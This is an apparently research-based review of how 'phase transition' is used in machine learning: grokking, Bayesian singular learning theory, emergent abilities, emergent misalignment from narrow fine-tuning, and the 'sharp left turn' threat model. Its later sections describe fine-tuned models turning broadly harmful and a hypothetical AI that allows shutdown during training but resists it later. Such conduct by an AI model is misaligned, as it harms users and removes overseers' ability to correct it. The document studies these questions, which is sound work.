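The network soon gets every training pair right by memorising the answers, but it fails on nearly all the others. After much more training, its accuracy on unseen pairs rises steeply, often to almost 100%. Its internal activity also becomes organised around a few regular wave patterns, which suit arithmetic on a circle.

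Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) based the title of *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* on measurements of how groups of neurons share information during training. They used a single modulus, 97, and five networks for each setting, so they couldn't check whether the change sharpens with size. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions against this looser use of "phase transition". Grokking experiments usually have no built-in large-size limit, and test accuracy is a weak order parameter because it is what needs explaining.

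### Thirteen primes and fifty seeds

Bi and colleagues used the modulus *p* (the order of the group) as the size of the system. They chose only prime moduli because a clock with 12 hours, for example, contains smaller clocks with 3 or 4. Their control parameter was the fraction of all pairs that the network trained on.

For the order parameter they needed something other than accuracy. They ran unseen pairs through each network, recorded its internal activity and separated the variation in that activity into independent patterns, from strongest to weakest. The spectral head–tail contrast is

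*m* = log(share of variation in the top five patterns / share in all the others)

The contrast is 0 if the top five patterns account for half of the variation, 2.2 if they account for 90%, and 4.6 if they account for 99%. A high contrast means that a few patterns dominate, as they do after grokking.

The team trained small transformers, the kind of network that language models use, all with the same settings. The first round covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and 10 training fractions from 0.15 to 0.80. For each combination, they trained 50 networks from different random seeds, which set the starting weights, among other things. This gave 6,500 networks for addition. They averaged each network's contrast over the last part of its training.

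The contrast rose more steeply at larger primes, within roughly the same range of fractions. The Binder curves crossed near a fraction of 0.39, with no significant drift with size. Physicists designed the Binder cumulant for quantities such as magnetisation, which can point either way. The contrast has no such symmetry, so Bi and colleagues call these curves "Binder-like".

A second round covered the boundary in more detail, with six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 fractions from 0.36 to 0.46. The crossings were now near 0.42, and their spread narrowed from 0.057 to 0.019.

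To test for a crossover, the team took the largest fluctuation at each prime and fitted two curves, a power law, which grows without limit, and *A*(1 − *e*^(−*bp*)), which levels off. They compared the fits with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score based on a curve's errors and its number of adjustable constants, where lower is better. Both curves have two constants, so the difference in score depended only on the errors. The power law scored 11.4 points lower in the first round and 16.8 lower in the second. If each prime supplied one data point, the levelling curve's squared error was about 2.4 times the power law's in the first round and 16 times in the second. The power law also scored lower for subtraction, by 9.2 points, and multiplication, by 8.7, which the team tested only in the first round.

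Whether the transition is continuous or first-order is still unresolved. At a first-order transition, the lowest point of the Binder curve should become clearly negative in large systems, and the networks should split into two groups, one ordered and one not. In the first round, the lowest point trended toward about zero as *p* increased, which suggested a continuous transition. In the second, it trended toward −0.67, which suggested a first-order one, but the 50 networks at each setting still formed one group rather than two.

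### What the tests leave uncertain

These experiments vary the amount of training data and compare the networks at the end of training. "Grokking" usually means the late jump in accuracy during a single training run. A sharp change in the results at a certain amount of data doesn't show that the jump over time is a phase transition.

The length of training may also affect where the boundary falls. Each network trained for at most 40,000 steps of 512 examples. At a training fraction of 0.4, that allows about 18,000 passes through the training data when *p* is 53, but only about 325 when *p* is 397. Some networks just below the boundary might have grokked with more training.

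The modulus is an unusual measure of size. A larger iron bar contains more of the same atoms, whereas a larger prime gives the network a different and bigger task. Bi and colleagues argue that changing the modulus at least keeps the family of tasks the same, which changing the network's width or depth would not do. That is reasonable, but they also fixed the width of the network's internal representation at 128 for every prime, and they expect that the network's capacity could become the bottleneck at much larger primes. So it is unclear what an infinite version of this system would be, and they don't claim to have found one. They tested only one network design, and the boundary might behave differently in others.

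The AIC scores are weaker evidence against a crossover than they appear, because the levelling curve used to represent one can never grow faster than in proportion to *p*. If the true peak grew slowly at first, then quickly, and levelled off beyond the largest prime tested, the power law would still score better, even though the change was a crossover. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a simple alternative to the power law.

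The fluctuations also differ from those in physics, which come from a single material at a fixed temperature and are connected by a law to how strongly the material responds to an outside push. Here they are differences among 50 separately trained networks, and nobody has derived such a law for those. The physical formula also multiplies the variance by the size of the system, while Bi and colleagues multiply it by the number of seeds, which is always 50. Their measure can therefore grow only if the networks become more spread out. In the example with molecules, the variance of the share in state B never exceeds 1/4, even at a genuine transition. The spread might grow simply because the contrast has no upper limit and may cover a wider range of values at larger primes.

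A well-measured continuous transition has stable critical exponents, which describe how quantities change close to the transition point. One of them, 1/*ν*, governs how fast the transition narrows as the system grows. The team's estimates of 1/*ν* ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which primes they compared. The experiments moderately support a boundary that behaves like a phase transition for this network, this kind of task and this range of primes. They give much weaker evidence about any infinite limit, because the largest prime is less than eight times the smallest.

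### Other physical accounts

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) derives a first-order transition for networks trained long enough to settle into a statistical equilibrium, in the limit where the input dimension, network width and amount of data all become large. The order parameter is how closely a neuron's weights match a useful feature of the task. At a critical amount of data, some neurons' weights align with the feature while the rest remain unaligned, much as droplets form in a vapour. The theory has a proper large-size limit, but it describes the equilibrium, so it doesn't explain why networks take so long to reach it. Its main approximation also removes the gap between training and test performance.

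*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) reports that later researchers looked for the barrier this account implies, didn't find one, and proposed that the network relaxes slowly, as glass does. Ersoy and Wiesner's own explanation is closer to supercooled water, which can stay liquid below 0 °C until something disturbs it. They studied linear networks, which compute their output using only matrix multiplications, with a penalty on large weights. Varying the penalty causes first-order transitions, which can leave a network trapped in a state that captures only some features of the data. Random noise in training eventually knocks the network out of that state.

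When Ersoy and Wiesner started a network in such a trap, it stayed there for about 5,500 passes through the data and then escaped abruptly. A network that started from random weights took about 10 passes. The escape time grew exponentially as they reduced the learning rate, the size of each training step, which is what the theory of thermal escape predicts. This is good evidence that traps can cause long delays. But the randomly started network avoided the trap, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary grokking works this way. A linear network also can't memorise its examples in this task, and Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that memorisation may not be essential to grokking.

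Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, found a continuous transition in models simple enough to solve exactly. The simplest model sorts numbers into two classes by comparing them with a threshold. A small gap separates the classes, so any threshold inside the gap sorts every number correctly. Training moves the threshold smoothly towards the gap, and the test error falls at a steady rate, reaching zero when the threshold arrives. The error then stays at zero, so its curve has a sharp corner like the one for iron. But this corner comes from the gap in the data. The model has only one adjustable number, so the corner doesn't require a large system or parts that act together.

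In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) studied networks with *N* weights, where *N* ranged from 81 to 2,001. During training, Wang fed each network's gradients (which determine how each weight changes) into a simulation based on an earthquake model. In the simulation, large gradients pass part of their value to their neighbours and can set off avalanches. The largest avalanche grew in proportion to *N*^*D*, and the exponent *D* rose from 0.90 before the networks learned their task to 1.20 afterwards. Doubling the number of weights therefore made the largest avalanche about 1.9 times as big before the change and 2.3 times after it.

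The task was XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has only four possible input pairs, and Wang used all four for both training and testing, so there were no unseen examples to test for grokking. Wang reports the same pattern for modular addition in a companion study. *D* rose gradually during training, and a rise in an exponent does not show that anything becomes singular in a large system. Wang calls the change both a "phase transition" and a "crossover", although finite-size scaling is used to tell the two apart.

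Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, copied the physics most extensively. They treated training time as an inverse temperature, the total squared size of the weights as the order parameter, and weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, as a magnetic field. They then used the renormalization group, a method that repeatedly merges neighbouring particles into blocks and tracks how the forces between them change. Neurons have no natural neighbours, so the researchers arranged them along a line by how strongly they interact. From this they calculated five critical exponents, which matched direct fits to the training data to within 10%.

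Five matches are more than one would expect from a loose metaphor, but the team had considerable freedom in its analysis. They fitted the exponents to different stretches of training. They also placed the transition at pass 145, where test accuracy rises fastest, although the fluctuations peaked at pass 118. In a very large magnet, the fluctuations would peak at the transition. The team notes that differences between training runs are not thermal fluctuations and describes its thermodynamic terms as effective descriptions.

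| Account | Size | Order parameter | What varies | Type of transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | modulus | contrast between strong and weak patterns | share of pairs in training | unresolved |
| Rubin and colleagues | input dimension, width and data | neurons' match to a useful feature | data, noise or width | first-order |
| Ersoy and Wiesner | not varied | number of features learned | penalty on weights | first-order, with delayed escape |
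| Žunkovič and Ilievski | not needed in the simplest model | test error | training time | continuous |
| Wang | number of weights | avalanche exponent | training time | "dimensional" |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | modulus | squared size of the weights | training time and weight decay | continuous |

Some of these accounts could be true together, because they concern different changes. For instance, there could be a first-order transition as the amount of data varies, but a smooth change over time. But a researcher who reads that grokking "is a phase transition" can't tell which of these claims the writer means, or whether anyone has tested it.

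### Phase transitions in a Bayesian posterior

The term has a separate technical meaning in singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. The theory concerns the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each setting given the data. A region of weight space gets more probability if its settings fit the data well, and also if it contains a large volume of settings that fit almost equally well.

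Both effects appear in the region's free energy, which for large *n* is approximately

*F* = *nL* + *λ* log *n*

where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the lowest loss in the region and log is the natural logarithm. The region's share of the posterior is proportional to *e*^(−*F*), so a lower free energy means a larger share.

The learning coefficient *λ* measures how quickly the volume of good weight settings shrinks as the limit on the loss gets stricter. If the loss may exceed its minimum by at most *ε*, that volume is roughly proportional to *ε*^*λ*. For a model with one weight *w* and loss *w*², making *ε* 100 times smaller makes the range of good weights 10 times narrower, so *λ* is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, which is flatter near its minimum, the range gets only about 3.2 times narrower, so *λ* is 1/4. In this sense, regions with a low *λ* are simpler.

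Suppose one region is simple and another fits better, with a loss 0.01 lower but a *λ* 5 higher. The better fit lowers the second region's free energy by 0.01*n*, while its greater complexity raises it by 5 log *n*.

| Examples, *n* | Advantage from lower loss | Cost of complexity | Posterior share of the better-fitting region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | almost 0% |
| 4,000 | 40.0 | 41.5 | 19% |
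| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 50% |
| 4,400 | 44.0 | 41.9 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 46.1 | almost 100% |

The posterior switches from one region to the other near 4,200 examples. In this theory, that switch is the phase transition. Each region's share of the posterior still changes smoothly when *n* is finite, so the term refers to a change in which region dominates, not to a true singularity.

Chen, Lau and colleagues tested such a prediction in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). Their network compresses six numbers into two and is trained to restore them. It represents each number as an arrow in a plane, and the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. A pentagon effectively leaves out one number and has a loss of 0.0687 and a *λ* of 7, while a hexagon includes all six and has a loss of 0.0482 and a *λ* of 8.5.

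These figures alone put the switch at about 445 examples. The full formula also contains smaller terms, which the team estimated from their prior over the weights. Including these terms moved the prediction to 601. When the team sampled from the posterior, the hexagon took over between 600 and 700 examples. The theory therefore works well here, though the smaller terms raised the prediction by about a third.

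### Why training need not follow the posterior

The posterior covers every setting of the weights, so its probability can move between distant regions as data accumulates. Ordinary training moves a single set of weights in small steps and may never get from one region to another. Chen, Lau and colleagues also trained their network in the ordinary way on 1,000 examples, well past the predicted switch. Some runs moved from a square to a pentagon, but they never saw one move from a pentagon to a hexagon. They state that the two kinds of transition need not be related, but conjecture that a Bayesian transition usually underlies the jumps seen in training.

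*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) discusses another reason grokking fits the Bayesian picture awkwardly. A Bayesian transition happens as the number of examples grows, but a network groks on a fixed training set. The memorising and generalising solutions also both fit the training data almost perfectly. If their losses are equal, their free energies differ only by the gap in *λ* times log *n*. The solution with the lower *λ* is then preferable at every *n* above 1, so there is no critical number of examples at which the preference switches.

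Cullen and colleagues therefore use *λ* to compare solutions and attribute the timing of grokking to training dynamics. They trained 100 networks on addition modulo 53 and estimated *λ* from the training data alone. The estimate rose, then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs improved, which fits a move from a complex solution to a simpler one.

Their formulas alone don't predict this fall. For a network with 1,024 hidden neurons, the size they used, the formula for memorising gives at most about 27,000, while the one for generalising gives about 81,000. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the memorising formula holds the hidden layer fixed. Cullen and colleagues also warn that trained networks may have a lower *λ* than the generalising formula gives. The evidence for the fall is therefore the measured curve, and *λ* is difficult to measure. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning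 Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), a study of how far the free energy can predict when a model will grok, calls the measurement "extremely non-trivial" and relies on an approximate sampling method.

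## "Phase transition" in claims of sudden ability and sudden misalignment

Researchers also use "phase transition" in forecasts and warnings about large AI systems. Some say that abilities appear abruptly as models get larger, and others that a model can turn harmful within a short stretch of fine-tuning. Some also warn that a future AI could suddenly become too capable for the methods that had kept it safe. These claims are about change with model size, training steps and calendar time, respectively, and a change that is sudden on one of these scales may not be sudden on another. For example, a new model may have an ability that the previous one lacked entirely, but if it took a year to build, its developers had a year to prepare and can test it before anyone else uses it.

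### Abilities that small models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do. In its plots of performance against scale (model size or the amount of computation used in training), the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then climbs well above it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that in three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

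Sudden gains in ability have surprised people who build models. OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than chance, at any size, on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers thought the design or the training objective might be the cause, and suggested trying a different design of similar size. Google's later model PaLM, which had the same general design and 540 billion weights, scored above chance, so GPT-3's flat results had been poor evidence about what the design could learn.

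Wei and colleagues describe this pattern as a phase transition, which they define as a dramatic change that "would not have been foreseen by examining smaller-scale systems". Physicists do almost the reverse in finite-size scaling, where they study smaller systems to identify a transition. Finite-size scaling also needs a size that varies separately from the control parameter, and these graphs have none because scale is itself the control parameter. The term keeps only the steepness of the change from physics. It adds that the change is surprising, which depends partly on what people have measured.

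### Ten tokens, all of them correct

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token is correct. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its score on answers of *L* tokens is

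exact-match score = *p*^*L*

For a ten-token answer, steady progress on single tokens looks like this.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

Removing the first three errors raises the score by 11 points, and removing the next one and a half raises it by another 49. A small test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, a model with a true score of 0.1% will get every answer wrong about nine times in ten, so it appears to lack the ability altogether.

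Tokens aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a model always got either all ten tokens right or all ten wrong, its exact-match score would equal its accuracy per token, and the scoring would not make the curve steeper. The calculation therefore shows that harsh scoring can produce a jump, but experiments are needed to show that it caused a particular one.

Schaeffer and colleagues had four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. On longer answers, exact-match scores jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make the answer correct, performance improved steadily with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

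"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified there appeared under two scoring rules: exact match, and a multiple-choice rule that gives full credit if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. This figure matters because BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, so the abilities could have appeared under other rules too. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

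Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can disguise gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved with model size even where accuracy was flat. They considered this an incomplete explanation of sudden jumps, partly because multiple-choice tests showed jumps too. But marking multiple-choice answers right or wrong also imposes a threshold, which weakens that objection. A similar threshold may contribute to the flat floors of safety basins.

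### Predicting the curve

If scoring causes the jumps, a smooth formula should be able to predict them. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tried this at Apple with models of up to 17 billion weights and twelve benchmarks. Their formula is

−log *Q* = *A* / *C*^*α*

where *Q* is accuracy, *C* is the computation used in training, and *A* and *α* are constants fitted to each benchmark. (For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero.)

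Schaeffer and colleagues' calculation gives a formula of the same form. The logarithm of the exact-match score *Q* is *L* times the logarithm of the accuracy per token, so if one follows a power law, the other does too. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computation halves −log *Q*. A model that starts with a score of 0.01% then scores 1%, 10%, 32% and 56% after successive increases. Someone who saw only the first two results might conclude that the ability was absent, although the formula has no threshold.

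Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest, on a test of school mathematics problems, was 5.6. This is good evidence that forecasters can predict scores on a benchmark once models have started to improve on it. It is much weaker evidence about the flat stretch before that, because the team left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, which were too noisy to fit. Predicting where a model will first rise above chance is harder, and it is the prediction that matters for warning of unforeseen abilities.

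### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Berti and colleagues doubt that a better metric makes the jumps disappear. Counting wrong tokens is an odd way to judge arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 for 4237 + 5487 has made only one token error but is off by 7,000. They also note that Schaeffer and colleagues drew some of their smooth curves on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. On a few tasks, including French-to-English translation, the jump remained when the scoring gave partial credit.

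In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) changed the horizontal axis to pretraining loss instead, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and school mathematics, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed.

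For the exam questions, Du and colleagues found the same threshold when they measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but they discount this because the score can improve without the model getting better at the task. That is reasonable, since a model can reduce its squared errors by spreading its guesses more evenly.

Du and colleagues' results are evidence for a threshold, but they don't closely resemble a physical phase transition. Performance rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the curve has at most an abrupt change in slope there, not a jump. The three models also followed the same curve, although the largest had about 21 times as many weights as the smallest. In a finite-size test, physicists check whether the curve steepens as the system gets larger, and if it doesn't, they classify the change as a crossover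 rather than a phase transition. Du and colleagues weren't running such a test, though, and the number of weights may be the wrong measure of size.

Models with similar loss can also differ in what they can do. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers further trained two copies of a Llama 2 model on Basque, one of them with some English mixed in. Both copies learned to predict Basque text about equally well, but the one that also saw English gained eight points on multiple-choice tests between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never made a similar gain.

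The clearest jump in the survey comes from Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies' share of the text was below a critical level, a model memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. The jump also appeared in the loss, so right-or-wrong scoring didn't cause it. Gu and colleagues attribute the jump to the model's limited capacity, which goes to the biographies only when learning them lowers the loss more than learning more about the web text. This case is more like a physical transition than the others are, since the share of biographies can serve as the control parameter while the size of the model varies separately.

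A statistical study of two sets of public models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But the models differed in design and training. If each kind had a sharp threshold at a different size, the average over all of them would still look gradual.

### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Training is expensive, so researchers usually train one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used small transformers so they could train hundreds at each size, differing only in random seed. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly.

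The most common score jumped at a certain size, but around that size the share of successful runs and their average score rose only gradually. This could mislead someone who trains one model per size. Suppose the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. In about 54% of such four-model series, the results would change once from failure to success and stay there, which would look like a threshold. Different laboratories would put that threshold at different sizes, and it would not be a property of the size itself.

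The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues also graded each answer by the model's loss on its worst token, a measure that changes continuously, so harsh scoring didn't produce them. The one abrupt change they found was the first appearance of successful runs, which came when the models reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer when the team varied width instead. That minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

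To check this in language models, the team took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, randomly reset its final layers 80 times and trained each resulting copy on a mix of news and multiple-choice exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most copies scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the right format. With 10%, some stayed near zero and the rest scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. With more than 20%, all of them scored around that level or above. A model three times as large had no near-zero group at 10%. The groups therefore differed mainly in whether a copy had learned to answer with one of the options. This is strong evidence that chance can decide whether a run ends up in the high-scoring or low-scoring group, but only for small or partly reset models, since nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a leading model from scratch.

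*Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, but the disagreement has narrowed. The choice of scoring metric accounts for many of the reported jumps, and forecasters can predict much of the improvement that follows the flat stretch, but some thresholds remain under continuous measures. Berti and colleagues follow researchers who hold that a performance curve can't show whether an ability is emergent, and that showing this requires finding a reorganisation inside the model that explains the ability.

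A jump caused by scoring can still matter in practice. If a cyberattack needs ten steps and fails unless all ten succeed, exact match is the right way to score it. An attacker whose success rate per step rises from 80% to 95% goes from completing about 11% of attacks to about 60%. Measuring the steps separately would give earlier warning of this danger.

### Misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

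In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model broadly harmful. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The breadth of this effect is surprising, but it could develop gradually, so evidence for emergent misalignment is not by itself evidence for a sudden transition.

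Truong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, nevertheless calls phase transitions in alignment fine-tuning "an established empirical phenomenon". Truong mainly cites a 2025 study by Turner and colleagues, who froze a model's original weights and trained a very small add-on. Truong reports that the add-on learned a direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, and that the change was visible in its weights and in the model's behaviour. Truong also cites Arnold and Lörch (2025), who found that behaviour changed well after the size of the gradients peaked.

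"Established" is too strong a word for this evidence if "phase transition" is meant in the physics sense, because a change within a narrow window shows only that the curve is steep. Truong reports that Turner and colleagues found the transition in models of several families and sizes. This suggests that it is common, but a physicist would also need to know whether it gets sharper as the models get larger.

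Truong's own proposed explanation is that a model crosses a threshold at which it starts to represent itself and act on that representation. Truong defines the threshold as the weakest self-influence at which one measure reaches 0.5 and another reaches 0.1. Such a threshold exists even if both measures rise smoothly, just as a growing child first reaches one metre on a particular day. Truong lists results that would refute the proposal, including the absence of a sharp bend in how long safety training persists.

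### A transition that did not reappear

*An Emergent Mirage*, by Rao, Gong and colleagues (July 2026), reported a further test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has about 14 billion weights. The team used 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky answer and a safe one. They trained some copies of the model on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, and others in the order safe, risky, safe. They tried both a minimal add-on like the one Turner and colleagues had used and a larger one.

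To measure misalignment, they asked eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another language model rate the answers from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. This scoring is also harsh, since a drop in alignment rating from 31 to 29 can change an answer from acceptable to misaligned.

Training on risky advice again made the model broadly misaligned. Training on 40 safe examples then seemed to reverse this, and a second round of risky advice had little effect. Taken at face value, the same risky data had different effects depending on the model's earlier training. Physicists call this kind of dependence on history hysteresis, and often find it at first-order transitions. For example, supercooled water can stay liquid at a temperature where ice stays solid.

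The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues rewrote them to be about the same length, a second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again, and they report that the apparently rapid cure largely disappeared. They saw similar trends with medical advice. The model's resistance had come from this difference in the data, so it was not evidence of a lasting phase change.

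They also looked for the internal transition. At each point in training, they took the directions from the add-on's current weights to its weights five steps earlier and five steps later, and computed the cosine similarity between them. The similarity is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they turn right back. It spiked near step 200 of the first risky phase, but the spike didn't match the rise in misaligned answers. Later phases had no comparable spike, and the similarity went up and down whether the model was getting better or worse.

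This weakens the claim that a sharp internal turn reliably accompanies misalignment, but the test has limits. It used one base model and mostly one dataset. The spike comes from the minimal add-on, but Rao and colleagues compare it with misalignment scores labelled as coming from the larger one. If behaviour lags behind internal changes, as Arnold and Lörch found, the two needn't occur at the same time. The absence of a spike in the later phases is better evidence, because a delay can't explain it. Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment exists but may be less robust than earlier demonstrations suggested.

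### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares expects that some AI will eventually become able to master fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, well enough to threaten the whole world. He expects its capabilities to carry over to the new situations at that point, but not the training that made it safe. He calls this the "sharp left turn". It doesn't depend on an AI rewriting itself, since humans overtook other animals without redesigning their own brains.

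Soares's central analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes whose hunger and sexual desire led them to leave more descendants. When those descendants became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, but invented contraception and went on enjoying food. Similarly, an AI that allows people to switch it off during training might resist once it understands what being switched off would prevent.

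Soares argues that capabilities should carry over better than alignment because good reasoning forms an "attractor well". Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so different systems end up reasoning in similar ways, but he sees nothing comparable pulling their goals towards what people want. In terms of Christiano's ravine, goals are free to drift along the floor, though Christiano thought that corrigible systems would correct their goals as well. Even if Soares is right about the well, the change need not be sudden, because a system could move into it slowly.

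The evidence for suddenness again comes from human history. Soares argues that humans abruptly raised the limits of what animals can do, for instance in how fast and how high they can travel. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that this jump had a cause that AI development lacks. Most animals learn a great deal in their lifetimes, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and only small genetic changes pass to the next generation. Culture let humans get around this limit by passing on what they had learned.

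In Pope's rough calculation, a brain that makes two small updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if culture keeps only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it would accumulate knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as evolution does. AI developers don't discard billions of steps of learning for each step they keep, so they can't get a similar speedup by starting to keep what was lost.

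Pope's reply applies Hesse's requirement that the shared features be causally connected to the one being inferred. Humans and AI systems are both products of long optimisation, but the jump came from the bottleneck, which they don't share. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope goes too far in denying that evolution provides any evidence, because the same standard would rule out most historical comparisons whose causes people understand. The objection is fair in that evolution might still teach something about goals. But a forecast of a jump in AI needs a cause other than the bottleneck, and the objection doesn't supply one.

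Pope doesn't rule out rapid progress, since AI systems could speed up AI research or gather their own training data in fields such as biology. Pope expects both processes to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and easier to study beforehand, because developers can experiment with early versions. Pope also expects alignment methods to keep working through them. This claim is harder to support with past evidence, because people made most of the past improvements.

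### Which step needs speed

*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Vika, Varma and colleagues, 2022) sets out the argument as a series of claims: an AI's capabilities extend to many new areas, the alignment methods that worked before fail during the change, and people can't prevent or correct the failure. The paper treats a discrete phase transition as an optional addition that would make the danger worse.

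The first two claims could come true over decades. Only the third depends on speed, specifically on how fast capabilities grow relative to how fast people can respond. Suppose developers need six months to test a system, find what is wrong and repair it, while its capabilities grow along a smooth exponential curve. If capabilities double every two years, the system is 19% more capable by the time the repair is ready. If they double every month, it is 64 times as capable, and the repair was designed for a very different system. Both curves are smooth, so showing that progress is continuous does not answer the warning.

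A true discontinuity could be fairly harmless. If an ability appeared at an exact point in training, developers could stop there and examine the model for as long as they liked. The danger would come from not knowing where that point was, or from training past it.

A gradual failure can also surprise developers if their tests don't detect it, like the hidden flaw in the corrigibility calculation. Soares expects AI systems to do better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, which would give people false confidence. Evidence about the shape of capability curves can't resolve this part of the disagreement, which is about what the tests measure.

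How often people check an AI also matters. A later review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, compares Soares's view with the opposite view, that alignment carries over better than capabilities do. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much an AI acts on its own and how closely people supervise it. An AI that learns for months between checks can change a lot in that time, even if it changes only a little each day.

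## "Load-bearing" assumptions, reasoning steps and components

Builders call a wall load-bearing if it carries weight from above. People who call an assumption, a reasoning step or a part of a neural network load-bearing usually mean that the whole would fail without it. This is a stronger claim, because even a building can stay standing after someone removes a column that carried a lot of weight.

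### Where the weight goes

The weight of a floor passes through beams into columns and then into the ground, along a route engineers call a load path. If a floor has only one load path, it falls when any part of that path fails. In 1968 a gas explosion at Ronan Point, a London tower block, blew out a load-bearing wall near the top, and one whole corner of the building collapsed. According to *UFC 4-023-03* (2005), US Defense Department design criteria, this accident led to the first national building standards against such collapses. One method in those standards requires designers to prove that a structure could bridge over a missing part without too much damage.

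A redundant structure has spare load paths. Suppose three columns, each able to carry 100 tonnes, share a load equally.

| Total load | All three standing | One removed | Two removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 each | 45 each | 90, holds |
| 180 | 60 each | 90 each | 180, fails |
| 240 | 80 each | 120 each, fails | 240, fails |

With a load of 180 tonnes, an inspector could remove any one of the three columns, see the building stand, put the column back and try the next. The inspector might then report that none of them is load-bearing, even though together they hold up the whole building. If three contractors relied on that report and each removed a different column, the building would fall when the second column was removed. The result also depends on the load, since all three columns are needed at 240 tonnes and any one is enough at 90.

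These figures assume that the beams can move weight from one column to another. If each column held up its own separate piece of floor, removing one would drop 60 tonnes of floor, even though the other two columns had 80 tonnes of spare capacity between them. An engineer quoted in Building Design+Construction therefore recommends tying a building's parts together as well as providing spare load paths. Removing one column at a time may also be too mild a test, since a bomb can damage several that stand close together, as *New Methodology of Designing for ATFP Using Modified Alternate Load Path Method* points out.

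The other uses of the term have parts that correspond to these.

| Role | Building | Plan or argument | Written reasoning | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | weight | success of the plan, or strength of the conclusion | final answer | score of the next word |
| Part | column | assumption | sentence | layer, or part of one |
| Removal | taking the column away | supposing the assumption false | cutting or replacing the sentence | replacing the part's output |
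| What can adjust | beams and other columns | fallbacks and other premises | later sentences | later layers |

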